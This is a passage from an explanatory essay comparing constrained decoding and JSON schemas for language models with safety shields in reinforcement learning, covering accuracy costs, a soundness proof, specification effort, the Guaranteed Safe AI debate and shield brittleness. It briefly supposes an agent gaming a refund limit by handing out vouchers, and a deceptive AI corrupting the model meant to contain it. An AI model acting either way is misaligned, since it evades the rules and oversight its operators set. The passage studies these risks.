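| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

On easy school maths, none of the four models moved by more than four points under JSON.

Fan's result for Haiku differs from that of Lee and colleagues, who found no JSON penalty for the same model, mostly because the tests were set up differently. Fan's main test stopped each answer at 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON answers hit that limit. With 8,192 tokens, the maximum that Lee and colleagues allowed, Haiku's JSON score rose to 84.0%. Lee and colleagues also used much simpler schemas. When Fan cut the schema to one field for reasoning and one for the answer, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its free-text score in the same batch.

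GPT-4o-mini never hit the token limit, and raising the limit improved its score by only two points, so running out of tokens does not explain its loss. Fan suggests that keeping track of fields, brackets and quotation marks competes with the mathematics. When GPT-4o-mini could reason first and produce the JSON afterwards, it recovered 87% of the loss. A schema with no place for reasoning was even worse for GPT-4o, whose score fell to 17%.

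Fan is less convincing on the claim that strong models lose no accuracy. A later rerun of Sonnet with the long schema scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to changes on the provider's side, but this unexplained 30-point swing is nearly as big as the effect under study. The larger Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on another set of competition problems, though with only 133 problems that could be chance. Fan also did not test grammar masks. The losses in the table come from the request for JSON, so they support the view that the prompt causes most of the harm.

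### Why a sound constraint cannot lower the chance of the correct answer

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions the mask can't do any harm. Their proof holds the prompt $x$ and the model's reasoning $R$ fixed and looks only at the final answer. Suppose the correct answer $Y^*$ consists of the tokens $s_1^*, \dots, s_T^*$. Without a mask, the model produces it with probability

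$$P(Y^* \mid x, R) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t^* \mid x, R, s_{<t}^*)$$

where $s_{<t}^*$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. At each step the mask removes some tokens and divides the probability of every remaining one by $Z_t$, the total probability of the tokens that qualify. A sound constraint is one that never excludes the correct answer. If the constraint is sound, every token of $Y^*$ qualifies, and the probability with the mask is

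$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_{t=1}^{T} Z_t} \;\ge\; P(Y^* \mid x, R)$$

Each $Z_t$ is a probability, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it can't make the result smaller. The chance of a correct answer stays the same if the model would never have picked a forbidden token along the way, and rises otherwise.

In the earlier example, where the schema has the single field `value`, the model gave the correct tokens `{"`, `ue` and `8` probabilities of 0.24, 0.70 and 0.60. If every other step is certain, it writes the correct record about 10% of the time without the mask. The tokens that the mask allows at those three steps had total probabilities of 0.36, 0.70 and 0.70, which multiply to 0.176. With the mask, the model therefore writes the correct record about 57% of the time (0.101 / 0.176).

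The same reasoning applies to software that always picks the most probable token instead of drawing at random. If the correct token already had the highest score, removing other tokens doesn't change which one is picked.

In this proof, an answer is correct only if it is also in the required format, so a model that replies "Eight" in plain prose has failed. This explains why Nguyen and colleagues find that masks help, while Lee and colleagues, who gave credit for right answers in the wrong format, find that they hurt a little. A human reader would accept such answers, but a program that expects JSON would not.

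Nguyen and colleagues tested the result on open-weight models from 1.7 to 27 billion parameters. On school maths and two letter-joining tasks, adding constraints never lowered a model's mean score when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. Some of the gains were very large simply because constraints made the answers parseable. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% on school maths in JSON, where almost none of its unconstrained answers could be parsed.

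The more informative gains came from constraints that encoded facts about the answer. When the task is to join the last letters of four names, the answer must have four letters, and a schema can require that. Llama 3 8B, which reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON, scored 53.6% with or without enforcement of the format alone. Requiring four letters raised the score to 71.0%. In one case, a model had worked out the right letters but wrote "aaday", and with the constraint it wrote "aady".

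### Where the guarantee stops

The proof does not cover constraints that exclude the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested a similar case with film reviews. The prompt asked the model to label each review Positive or Negative, but the mask banned both words and allowed only alternatives such as "Enjoyable" or "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points across four models, although the alternatives expressed the same judgement. Restricting the models to the two requested labels had not reduced accuracy.

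A schema can also exclude answers that its user would accept. Many models wrap JSON in Markdown code fences, and if the evaluation accepts the wrapped version but the schema forbids it, the constraint is no longer sound. Bugs can have the same effect. When Geng and colleagues ran the official JSON Schema test suite, llama.cpp blocked valid data in at least one test in 18 of the 45 categories, Outlines in 16, Guidance in seven and XGrammar in five, though XGrammar let invalid data through in 38.

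A bigger gap is that the proof doesn't cover reasoning inside the constraint. It compares the same reasoning with and without a mask on the answer, but a model that has to reason in a JSON field may reason differently. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the constraint could then help or hurt. When they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", maths scores generally improved, but Qwen3.5 4B lost 6.6 points on competition problems. The losses on JSON maths that Lee and colleagues measured under the mask don't contradict the proof, because their models reasoned inside the format. The proof also doesn't cover Haiku's truncated answers, since it assumes that the model finishes its answer.

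The last limit is that the proof compares a masked run with a single unmasked run, while a developer without a mask could discard invalid answers and try again. In the earlier example of distortion, the grammar allows only `a` and `ba`. If `a` is correct, the model produces it in 6% of unmasked runs and 60% of masked runs, as the proof requires. But 94% of the valid answers from unmasked runs are `a`, so retrying would be far more accurate than masking, though it would take about sixteen attempts per valid answer.

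The cause is that the mask looks only at whether a token leaves a valid completion, not at how probable that completion is. Retrying keeps the model's own proportions between complete answers. Lee and colleagues write this target as

$$p_{\text{ideal}}(x) \propto p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \in L]$$

where $L$ is the set of valid texts. Sampling from it exactly takes too much computation, and researchers have proposed several approximations. The measurements by Lee and colleagues suggest that these can recover only a little of the average loss, because most of it comes from the prompt.

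### What a shield does to reward

Part of this proof carries over to shields. A pre-shield renormalises just as a mask does, so for a fixed policy no permitted action becomes less likely. But the proof covers only answers that are right or wrong. When actions can earn intermediate rewards, a shield can lower the average reward even while making the best action more likely. Suppose an agent chooses among three actions with rewards of 10, 9 and 0, and their probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Its average reward is 8.2. If a shield removes only the action with reward 9, the other two each have probability 0.5 and the average drops to 5.

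Whether a shield lowers reward also depends on whether the reward accounts for accidents. The delivery drone at the alley had crash risks of 8.8% for the alley, 3.0% for the detour and 2.3% for hovering, and its policy chose them with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Suppose the reward is 10 for a safe flight through the alley, 8 for a safe detour and 0 for hovering. These rewards, like the risks, are invented.

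| Limit on risk | Permitted actions | Average reward if a crash earns 0 | Average reward if a crash costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | All three | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| 5% | Detour, hover | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| 0% | Hover only, as the least risky | 0 | −2.3 |

The 5% shield looks like a harmful restriction when crashes carry no penalty, but it more than doubles the reward when the penalty is large. A limit of zero is bad in both cases because no action meets it, so the drone falls back on hovering and never delivers the package.

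Könighofer and colleagues use sensors to show how a shield can be too strict. Assuming that sensors never fail is too optimistic, but assuming that they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. Tolerating some risk helps only if the shield assesses that risk over a limited period. Over an unlimited period, even very rare events eventually happen, so the shield would reject nearly every action. They suggest a period such as the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

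The table assumes a fixed policy, but a learning agent can adapt. A drone that trains under the 5% shield can learn to take the detour instead of hovering, which would earn it about 7.8 if crashes carry no penalty. Könighofer and colleagues note that learning algorithms that settle on a policy without a shield also settle on one with a shield, provided the shield's rules don't change over time.

Training can suffer in other ways, particularly with a post-shield, which overwrites the agent's choices. This can slow exploration and lead the agent to credit rewards to the wrong actions. If the agent chooses the alley but the shield makes it take the detour, the agent may credit the detour's reward to the alley and learn to prefer an action it never took. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action the shield carried out, and replacing unsafe actions with similar ones or with the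 agent's second choice.

The environment model causes a different kind of loss. Alshiekh and colleagues promise "minimum interference", meaning that their shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety. But the shield relies on a simplified model to identify danger. They require that model to include everything the real environment can do, and they allow it to include things the environment can't do. In their water tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because up to 2 litres may flow in each second. If an engineer is unsure of the pump and sets the maximum flow in the model to 3 litres per second, the limit falls to 90. The agent then loses three litres of usable capacity, even though the real flow never exceeds 2 litres per second.

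The shield keeps the drone out of the alley because the alley is dangerous, which is the shield's purpose, while the tank loses capacity because the model is wrong. These examples show where the losses come from, but not how large they are on real machines. To measure this, engineers would have to train the same robot with several risk limits and with no shield, and report both the reward and the accidents.

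### Did cost decide what people adopted?

Schemas spread while there were good reasons to believe that they reduced capability, which is a problem for the explanation based on capability loss. Tam and colleagues published their warning about this loss in the same month that OpenAI launched its feature, and most of the evidence that the mask does not cause it dates from 2025 and 2026. In the meantime, Google extended schema enforcement to a second model and Anthropic built its own version. The models developers had at OpenAI's launch, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were the two that lost 12 and 28 points in Fan's test of hard maths with a long schema.

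A defender of the explanation could reasonably reply that few people use schemas for competition maths, and that formats reduce accuracy only slightly on easy tasks such as pulling a date and a price out of an email. But this doesn't account for all the losses. In single runs, GPT-4o-mini also lost 24 points on tracking swapped objects and 19 on a broad test of law, physics and philosophy.

A better defence is that most of the loss in capability came from asking for JSON, which developers were already doing long before anyone offered a mask, because their programs needed it. For them, the relevant comparison is between the last two rows of Lee and colleagues' averages, where adding the mask lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and raised the share of valid answers from 56% to 92%. That is a good trade for anyone whose program fails on invalid input. An agent without a shield usually isn't built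 to obey the safety specification at all, so its developers haven't already accepted most of the loss that a shield would bring.

Schemas may also reduce capability so little partly because they were widely adopted. A provider has a reason to train for a constraint once many customers use it. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on complicated schemas before the launch, and the collapse of gpt-5.4-nano in XML suggests what happens with a format that gets less attention. If shields had become popular, developers might have put similar effort into training agents to work well with them.

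A large loss of reward does not explain much of the neglect of shields. The user sets the risk limit and can loosen it until the loss is acceptable, so a poor result at a limit of zero is no reason to reject shields with looser limits. Pranger and Könighofer, who build shields and would hear the complaints, did not include lost reward among their reasons for the lack of use.

Soundness distinguishes schemas from shields better than average capability cost does. A developer's schema describes what their own program can accept. An answer outside it would be useless to that program even if true, so the constraint is sound almost by definition. A schema can still be wrong, for example if a form has no category for an unusual case, but the developer can usually find and fix the problem by studying only their own software. A shield is sound if it never excludes the best safe action, which depends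 on how well its model represents things outside the software, such as wind, pumps and other traffic. Errors in that model can make the shield block safe actions if the model is too cautious, or permit dangerous ones if it is careless.

Reinforcement learning offers a rough test of this idea, because researchers there adopted masks that remove illegal moves from games. These masks work like a pre-shield, and they can't remove a useful move because the rules of the game determine exactly which moves are illegal. Their adoption fits the view that people accept constraints they know to be sound. It fits equally well with the simpler view that people adopt constraints that are easy to build, since the rules also supply the mask and nobody has to write a model of the environment.

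## Specification effort as the explanation

Developers who enabled structured outputs in 2024 often had most of the schema already. Developers who wanted a shield needed a safety specification and an environment model, and usually nobody had written either. Specification effort, the work and expertise needed to write a constraint and any model it depends on, could therefore explain why structured outputs spread and shields did not. Pranger and Könighofer give much the same reason for the neglect of shields, although they don't compare shields with schemas.

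### Schemas that already existed

A shop's software has a data type for orders long before anyone connects a language model to it. The type lists the fields and what each may contain, because the website, the warehouse and the accounts department all read the same record. OpenAI's programming libraries can generate a schema from such a type if it is written with Pydantic or Zod, common tools for defining data in Python and JavaScript. The libraries also convert the model's answer back into an object that the rest of the program can use.

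One of OpenAI's examples is an assistant that turns a question about late deliveries into a database query. The schema lists the one table the assistant may search, along with seven columns and six comparison operators. A developer can copy the table and column names from the database.

Existing schemas were also easy to find in bulk. For their benchmark, Geng and colleagues started from about 6,000 schemas that other researchers had gathered from public GitHub repositories by 2021, three years before OpenAI launched its feature. After cleaning, GitHub files make up 5,767 of the benchmark's 9,558 schemas. Another 1,064 come from Kubernetes, a system for running software on many computers, and 125 from the *Washington Post*. A dataset made for function calls by language models supplied 1,707, or 18%. Most people who wrote these schemas probably had another use in mind, such as checking a configuration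 file.

The collection shows that many schemas existed, but not that their owners reused them with language models. Some would have needed changes, because the providers accept only part of the JSON Schema standard. Trimming an existing schema is still much less work than modelling the wind around a drone.

### The model behind a shield

The safety rule for a shield can be very short. Könighofer and colleagues call the specification for their delivery drone simple, since it only forbids crashing into a building. Most of the work goes into the environment model. Users of Tempest, a tool by Pranger and Könighofer, have to write that model in PRISM, a language many reinforcement learning practitioners don't know.

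In one demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. A single move could look like this in PRISM:

```
[north] x=4 & y=1 -> 0.95:(y'=2) + 0.05:(x'=5)&(y'=2);
```

If the drone is in column 4 of the bottom row and flies north, it reaches the next row with probability 0.95. With probability 0.05 the wind also pushes it one column east, where there is a building. The wind direction varies from cell to cell, so the model has to describe what every action does in every kind of cell.

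Each number also needs a source. A researcher can choose 5% for a demonstration, but someone who models a real street has to measure the wind. Könighofer and colleagues note that there may be too little data to derive probabilities. The modeller can then use the stricter worst-case shield, which doesn't need probabilities.

The modeller must also decide what to leave out, and Pranger and Könighofer stress how much expertise this takes. A grid of 100 by 100 cells has 10,000 states. Recording the battery charge in 100 levels raises that to a million, and adding the position of a second drone raises it to ten billion. Tempest currently stores every state individually, which restricts it to small models. The specification determines what the modeller can safely leave out. If the rule covers only collisions, the drone's model can ignore temperature. It must include temperature if the rule also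 forbids running out of power in mid-air, because batteries hold less charge in the cold.

### What the new library automates

Besides writing a model, users of Tempest had to connect it to their learning software themselves. Pranger and Könighofer's new Python library, TempestPy, removes this step by integrating with Gymnasium, a standard interface between many popular learning libraries and their environments. The accompanying grid worlds, MiniGridSafe, come with software that writes the PRISM model automatically.

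| Task | Tempest alone | TempestPy, user's own environment | TempestPy, MiniGridSafe world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the risk of each action | Tempest | TempestPy | TempestPy |
| Connect the shield to the learning software | User | TempestPy | TempestPy |
| Write the environment model | User | User | MiniGridSafe |
| Match observations to states of the model | User | User | Not needed |
| State the safety rule and the risk limit | User | User | User |

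Simulated research may have lacked mainly a converter, because a simulator already describes exactly how its world responds to actions. That description is in Python, which shield software couldn't read, instead of PRISM. MiniGridSafe converts it to PRISM, much as OpenAI's libraries convert a data type. For simulated research, this weakens the claim that nobody had written the models.

The same method doesn't work for a real street, because no program defines how a street behaves. Even in simulation, MiniGridSafe's converter covers only its own grid worlds. Pranger and Könighofer still call the construction of faithful models "a formidable challenge" for anyone working in other environments.

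### A refund request and a fraudulent refund

The drone's rule is easy to state because a crash is easy to recognise on a map. Other safety rules are hard to state at all. Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. (The example is invented.) The developer wants each request in a fixed form and writes this data type:

```
class RefundRequest(BaseModel):
    order_id: str
    amount: float
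    reason: Literal["damaged", "late", "wrong item"]
```

The order number is text, the amount is a number, and the reason is one of three phrases. OpenAI's library can turn this description into a schema without further help because every term already has an exact meaning in software.

The shop's manager then adds that refunds must never be fraudulent. In the temporal logic that shield designers use, this also takes one line:

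$$G\big(\mathit{paid}(r) \rightarrow \neg\,\mathit{fraudulent}(r)\big)$$

The rule for refunds is that, at every moment, if the shop has paid refund $r$, then $r$ is not fraudulent. This formula is as short as the rule for the water tank, but somebody has to define its terms. Roughly, a claim is fraudulent if it is false, the customer knows it is false, and the customer makes it to get money.

| Part of the rule | Where software could look it up |
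|---|---|
| The shop has paid the refund | The payment records |
| The claim is false (the vase arrived intact) | No record settles it, though a photograph or a returned parcel is evidence |
| The customer knew that it was false | Nowhere |
| The customer made it to get money | Nowhere |

The law defines fraud, but a court applies that definition after hearing evidence about what a person knew and intended, which the shop's database does not record.

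The developer can write substitute rules using data that the software records. For instance, a refund may not exceed the price paid, and an account may receive at most two refunds in 90 days. Neither rule defines fraud. If 20 of 1,000 claims are dishonest, the two-refund limit might stop eight of them but also refuse 30 honest customers who had several bad deliveries. Dishonest customers who discover the limit can get around it by opening new accounts.

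*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses the same difficulty with the word "harm". People disagree about borderline cases, so a specification has to use a measurable stand-in. The stand-in may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a system optimises against it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. In the shop, an agent rewarded for satisfied customers might learn to hand out vouchers, which don't count towards the refund limit.

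Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the developer writes the rule in logic and a trained neural network decides whether a term such as "fraudulent" applies. The developer then doesn't have to define the term. But the shield could guarantee only that the shop pays no refund the network has flagged, so any fraud the network missed would get through.

The cap on the refund amount is also a safety rule, and it took almost no effort to specify. So effort depends less on whether a rule concerns safety than on whether the software already records what the rule mentions. If effort is why symbolic safety layers were not widely adopted, rules about amounts, accounts and file names should have spread much more easily than rules about fraud or harm.

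### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree about how far formal specifications can extend beyond cases like the drone. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose that AI systems in dangerous roles should have a quantitative safety guarantee. Their design combines a world model that predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the system against both. A shield has similar parts on a small scale.

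Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write safety specifications, such as rules that keep a robot from colliding with things or keep a drone within a safe region. They have also built world models by hand for the controllers of aircraft and self-driving cars. A specification can sometimes avoid a term that is hard to define by describing the whole system. For example, an engineer can state how far a car must stay from any person, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

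How accurate the world model must be depends on how long the guarantee has to last. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, then a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A modeller who wants a long guarantee has far more work to do, because the model must be more accurate. Pranger and Könighofer's published example has a horizon of 15 steps. For 99% confidence over that horizon, the model can be wrong at most about once in 1,500 steps. For the same confidence over 1,000 steps, it can be wrong at most about once in 100,000.

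Critics doubt that this work is feasible outside narrow settings. Ammann, one of the seventeen, answers several of them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Andrew Dickson, whom she quotes, argues that any proof applies to a simplified model rather than the world, and that a useful model would need very detailed data about its starting conditions. Ammann replies that the model has to be true but needn't be precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, for example, can still support a guarantee.

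Dickson also doubts that anyone could build a provably safe DNA synthesis machine. Ammann suggests comparing each of a virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of a human cell, to check whether any could help the virus enter. This would be much easier than simulating a whole body, though she concedes that the test would also exclude some useful gene therapies. In a comment below her post, Steve Omohundro, another of the seventeen, describes a simpler plan. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would refuse all others. A machine can check such a list as easily as a schema checks the three permitted reasons for a refund. The board would still have to work out which sequences are safe, so the plan moves the specification effort to the board.

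Ammann concedes that the approach is a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, and for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. The refund rule has both problems. She thinks the approach is better suited to electrical grids, supply chains and other fields with a solid scientific basis.

One commenter, who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, called the plan "vaporware". He thought its advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that it is feasible, and about the dangers of near-future AI when they argue that it is important. Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper was less than a year old and funded projects that could test it were under way. A third asked how much economically valuable work would allow formal checks of this kind. Ammann's post lists promising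 fields but does not estimate their share of that work.

Ammann and her critics mainly dispute that share, since they largely agree about chatbots. They also agree that the work takes a lot of effort today, and Ammann describes existing formally verified systems as very labour-intensive to create. This supports the claim that effort has held shields back, but it doesn't settle whether effort must continue to do so.

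### Specifications drafted by machines

Ammann expects AI to reduce the effort substantially. She imagines an assistant that suggests parts of a model, proposes edits and looks for surprising consequences that reveal a mistake, much as coding assistants already help programmers. Her early evidence is WorldCoder, a system in which a language model describes its environment in code. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but argues that the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling and specification. He adds that if this work requires an AI far beyond human ability, the help will arrive too late to make such an AI safe.

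Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which an AI system generates cases where two candidate specifications give different results. For the shop, it might invent a customer whose last three parcels all arrived broken. The shop would refuse the third claim under a limit of two refunds but pay it under a rule that requires photographs. The manager could then decide which result is right. This would save a lot of drafting, but the manager would still have to know what the shop wants.

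Ammann doesn't want to fully automate the modelling either, because a mistaken or deceptive AI could then corrupt the model that is supposed to contain it. She wants human experts to be able to audit the result. Even on her optimistic view, users of a shield would need someone who can read a formal model.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) also automates the repair of specifications, but without a language model. It uses a standard example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the software repairs the specification.

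1. A monitor detects that the assumption has failed and pauses the agent's normal operation.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumption to fit what happened.
3. A second program checks whether any controller can still obey both rules. If so, it computes a new shield.
4. If not, the learning program weakens one of the rules, and the second program computes a shield from the result.

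In the mine, no controller can obey both rules, because the pump would have to be on and off at once. A repair could keep the pump off, which risks a flood, or keep it running, which risks an explosion. Georgescu and colleagues make the change readable, so an engineer can see which rule was relaxed and why. But the two original rules don't rank a flood against an explosion, so a person has to make that judgement at some point. An engineer or other expert must also write the first specification and the functions that translate the agent's states and actions into its terms. The method therefore saves more effort on maintenance than on setup.

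A more ambitious proposal is to let the agent learn the environment model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should build environment models in a form that software can analyse formally. It cites work that measured how far a learned model departs from the real environment. If this approach succeeds, a user might need to supply little more than the safety rule. But Georgescu and colleagues observe that methods which learn the model usually give strong guarantees only once the model has become accurate, and an agent in the real world can cause an accident before then.

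### What would test the explanation

If effort is the main obstacle, more people should use shields once software removes that effort. TempestPy and MiniGridSafe allow a partial test because they saved some users more work than others. All TempestPy users can now attach a shield with ready-made code, but only those who work in MiniGridSafe also get the environment model without having to build it.

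If the missing connection to standard software was the main problem, shield use should rise even among researchers who still have to write their own models. If modelling was the main problem, the rise should be concentrated among MiniGridSafe users. If use rose in neither group, that would count heavily against the explanation, because shields have visible benefits in these grid worlds. In one of them, Pranger and Könighofer's agent has to reach a goal while an opponent tries to catch it. The agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid the opponent when it had a shield, but never learned to avoid capture reliably without one.

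The library came out in June 2026, too recently for published experiments to settle the matter. A fair count would leave out work by the library's developers and would compare shields with other safety methods, in case interest in the whole field is growing. The history of schemas can't replace this test, because demand for software built on language models was already growing when Google made schemas easier to write in 2025 by letting programmers reuse their existing data types.

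The effort of writing specifications doesn't deter everyone. Dalrymple and colleagues describe engineers who routinely write specifications and models for drones and medical devices. The effort may deter reinforcement learning researchers because they lack the training, or because an accident in a simulator does no real harm. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add automatic models for Isaac Lab, a simulation library for robotics, which could help distinguish these reasons. Researchers who intend to move a trained robot from the simulator to a laboratory have real accidents to avoid, and they would no longer have to write the model themselves.

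## Brittleness and the learned safeguards used instead

A safety specification can take an engineer a great deal of work and still fail in use, because symbolic rules are often brittle. They work perfectly while the world matches their assumptions but can fail completely when it doesn't. So even if specifications took no effort to write, developers might trust rules to enforce data formats but not safety.

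A program can check whether `{"value": 6}` fits its schema using only the text and the schema, but whether an answer is harmful also depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they will do with it. Suppose a developer blocks every answer that contains the word "poison". A parent whose child has swallowed detergent then gets no answer, because a good one would mention the poison control centre. A harmful answer that avoids the word still gets through. A longer list of words would catch more harmful answers but also block more helpful ones.

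### What a shield cannot see

The delivery drone also has this problem, although a collision is easier to define than a harmful text. Its shield's "absolute" guarantee is only as reliable as the learned system that supplies the labels, because, as Könighofer and colleagues warn, a shield depends on correct labels and cannot ensure them itself. If the camera software misses one wall in a thousand, the shield will let the drone fly into that wall, even though the proof behind the shield contains no error.

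The demonstrations by Könighofer and colleagues avoid this difficulty. In one of them, the drone shares a grid with a second drone, which the shield's model treats as an opponent trying to hit the first. The shielded drone never collided, even during training, while the unshielded one had to experience collisions to learn to avoid them. The simulation gives the shield the exact positions of both drones, so the shield does not rely on camera data that could be wrong.

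A shield can also fail because its model of the environment is wrong, even if its labels are perfect. Georgescu and colleagues measured the resulting loss in performance on their mine pump task, whose specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. They trained agents in a mine where this assumption held, then tested them in one where it could fail. Rewards in this task are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

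| Controller or agent | Success in training | Success in the changed mine | Reward in the changed mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent, no shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent, fixed shield with both rules | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent, self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

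The fixed shield went from complete success to complete failure because of one false assumption. Two methods that train an agent to respect the rules without a shield were just as brittle here, falling from 100% to 1%.

A second test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. The shield relied on a model in which oxygen fell at a steady rate, but in the test it began to fall twice as fast once it reached a certain level. The fixed shield failed in every run, while the self-repairing shield never failed. This time the two methods without a shield also stayed safe, but they scored only about 20 points because they had learned to be extremely cautious. The agent with the self-repairing shield scored 59.

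The scores for repair are perfect, but Georgescu and colleagues count a run as a success if it satisfies the *repaired* rules. In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping only when there is no methane, so a run in which the water stays high during a methane leak can still succeed. To ensure that the water eventually clears, they added an assumption that the methane always disperses at some point for two steps in a row. A real mine could break that assumption too. If a faulty sensor never reports the methane, the monitor detects no violation and the software repairs nothing.

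### Hidden states and uncertain probabilities

Other researchers have built shields that need less information. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues study agents that see only part of their surroundings. They add a program that lists every state the agent could be in, given what it has observed and done so far. The shield permits an action only if it is safe from every state on the list. For instance, if a drone in fog could be in either of two cells, and flying east from one of them leads into a wall, the shield forbids flying east until a new observation rules that cell out.

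The list could also help when the camera makes mistakes, if the model includes those mistakes. If the model allows for walls that look like open air, a picture of open air doesn't remove a possible wall from the list, so the shield still blocks moves that could hit it. But if the camera can be wrong anywhere, the drone may have hardly any permitted actions left.

To build a shield, Carr and colleagues need to know which events are possible, but not how likely each one is. If the rules only specify what to avoid, including an event that can't happen can at worst make the shield too strict. Omitting a possible event is more serious, because it generally makes it impossible to build a shield with the same hard guarantees.

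Researchers also looked at removing an overcautious shield after training. An agent can learn to imitate the shield if its developers phase it out slowly, but after a sudden removal the agent still has to learn to avoid some unsafe actions. Phasing out the shield replaces explicit rules with trained behaviour, which no longer has the shield's formal guarantee.

Shields with a risk limit need probabilities as well. The simple way to estimate them is to count. If the wind pushed the drone off course in 3 of 100 flights, the model uses 3% as though that were exact. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute a range that very probably contains the true value, and their shield assumes the worst value in the range. For an accident that never happened in $N$ trials, the top of the range is

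$$\hat{P} = 1 - \left(\frac{\tau}{2}\right)^{1/N}$$

where $\tau$ is the accepted chance that this particular range is wrong. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues want 95% confidence that all the ranges are right at once, so each one has to be much more certain than that. If the model has 1,000 ranges, $\tau$ is 0.05 divided by 1,000.

Suppose the drone has flown into the alley 100 times without a crash. The formula gives an upper limit of about 10%, so a shield with a 5% limit on risk has to keep the alley closed. After 1,000 flights without a crash, the upper limit is about 1%, and the shield can open the alley if the rest of the route is safe enough.

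Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this on three kinds of simulated task, including a version of Pac-Man. When data were scarce, shields built from simple counts often exceeded the permitted risk, while the robust shields stayed within it. The robust shields earned less reward at first, but earned nearly as much as a shield with full knowledge as the data grew, up to 20,000 trials for each action in each state. With very little data, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each safety figure comes from only 15 test runs, averaged over three random seeds, so the tests could easily have missed a slightly higher accident rate.

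The trials have to cover every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. That does no harm in a simulator, which these experiments used, but a delivery company could hardly fly drones into a real alley 1,000 times to measure how often they crash. The user must also know either which events are possible or the smallest probability any event can have. And the method assumes the labels are correct, so it doesn't help when a drone's camera misses a wall.

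Research in simulation meets these conditions easily because one program supplies both the labels and the probabilities, so brittleness doesn't explain well why shields were neglected there. It better explains why the owner of a real drone would neglect them, since the owner has to trust a camera and a model of the wind before trusting the shield.

### Valid records with wrong contents

Schemas also guarantee much less than a user might hope. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function, and scored format and contents separately. The masks came from two libraries, Outlines and XGrammar, and the table gives the results for XGrammar.

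| Model | Valid, no mask | Valid, with mask | Contents correct, no mask | Contents correct, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mask removed every format error and many content errors. On the receipt, two models had written prices as text, sometimes with a dollar sign, where the schema required numbers. With the mask, they wrote the correct numbers.

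Other errors remained. In a task that called for a web search and an email, the smallest model only ever requested the search. The record was still valid because the schema required at least one function call. Llama 3.2 1B produced both calls with XGrammar and received full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A stricter schema could have required two calls, but no schema could have ensured that the email's content was useful.

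Chavan wrote the tasks by hand, and with only 14 of them, one invalid record lowers a model's score by seven points, so the exact percentages mean little. But *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in a much larger test, which asked 21 models to extract facts from Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and recorded meetings, all supplied as text. GPT-5.4 returned a record that fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but it got 79.8% of the individual values right, and only 46.9% of its records had no mistakes.

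The best score for individual values was 83.0% on the passages, 67.2% on the documents and 23.7% on the meetings. The scoring is strict, so "United States" counts as wrong if the expected value is "American", and a correct list in the wrong order loses marks. JigsawStack, the company that produced the benchmark, has its own model in the comparison, though that model came sixth overall. Newer models may well do better, but improving the mask cannot close this gap, because the mask already does all it can.

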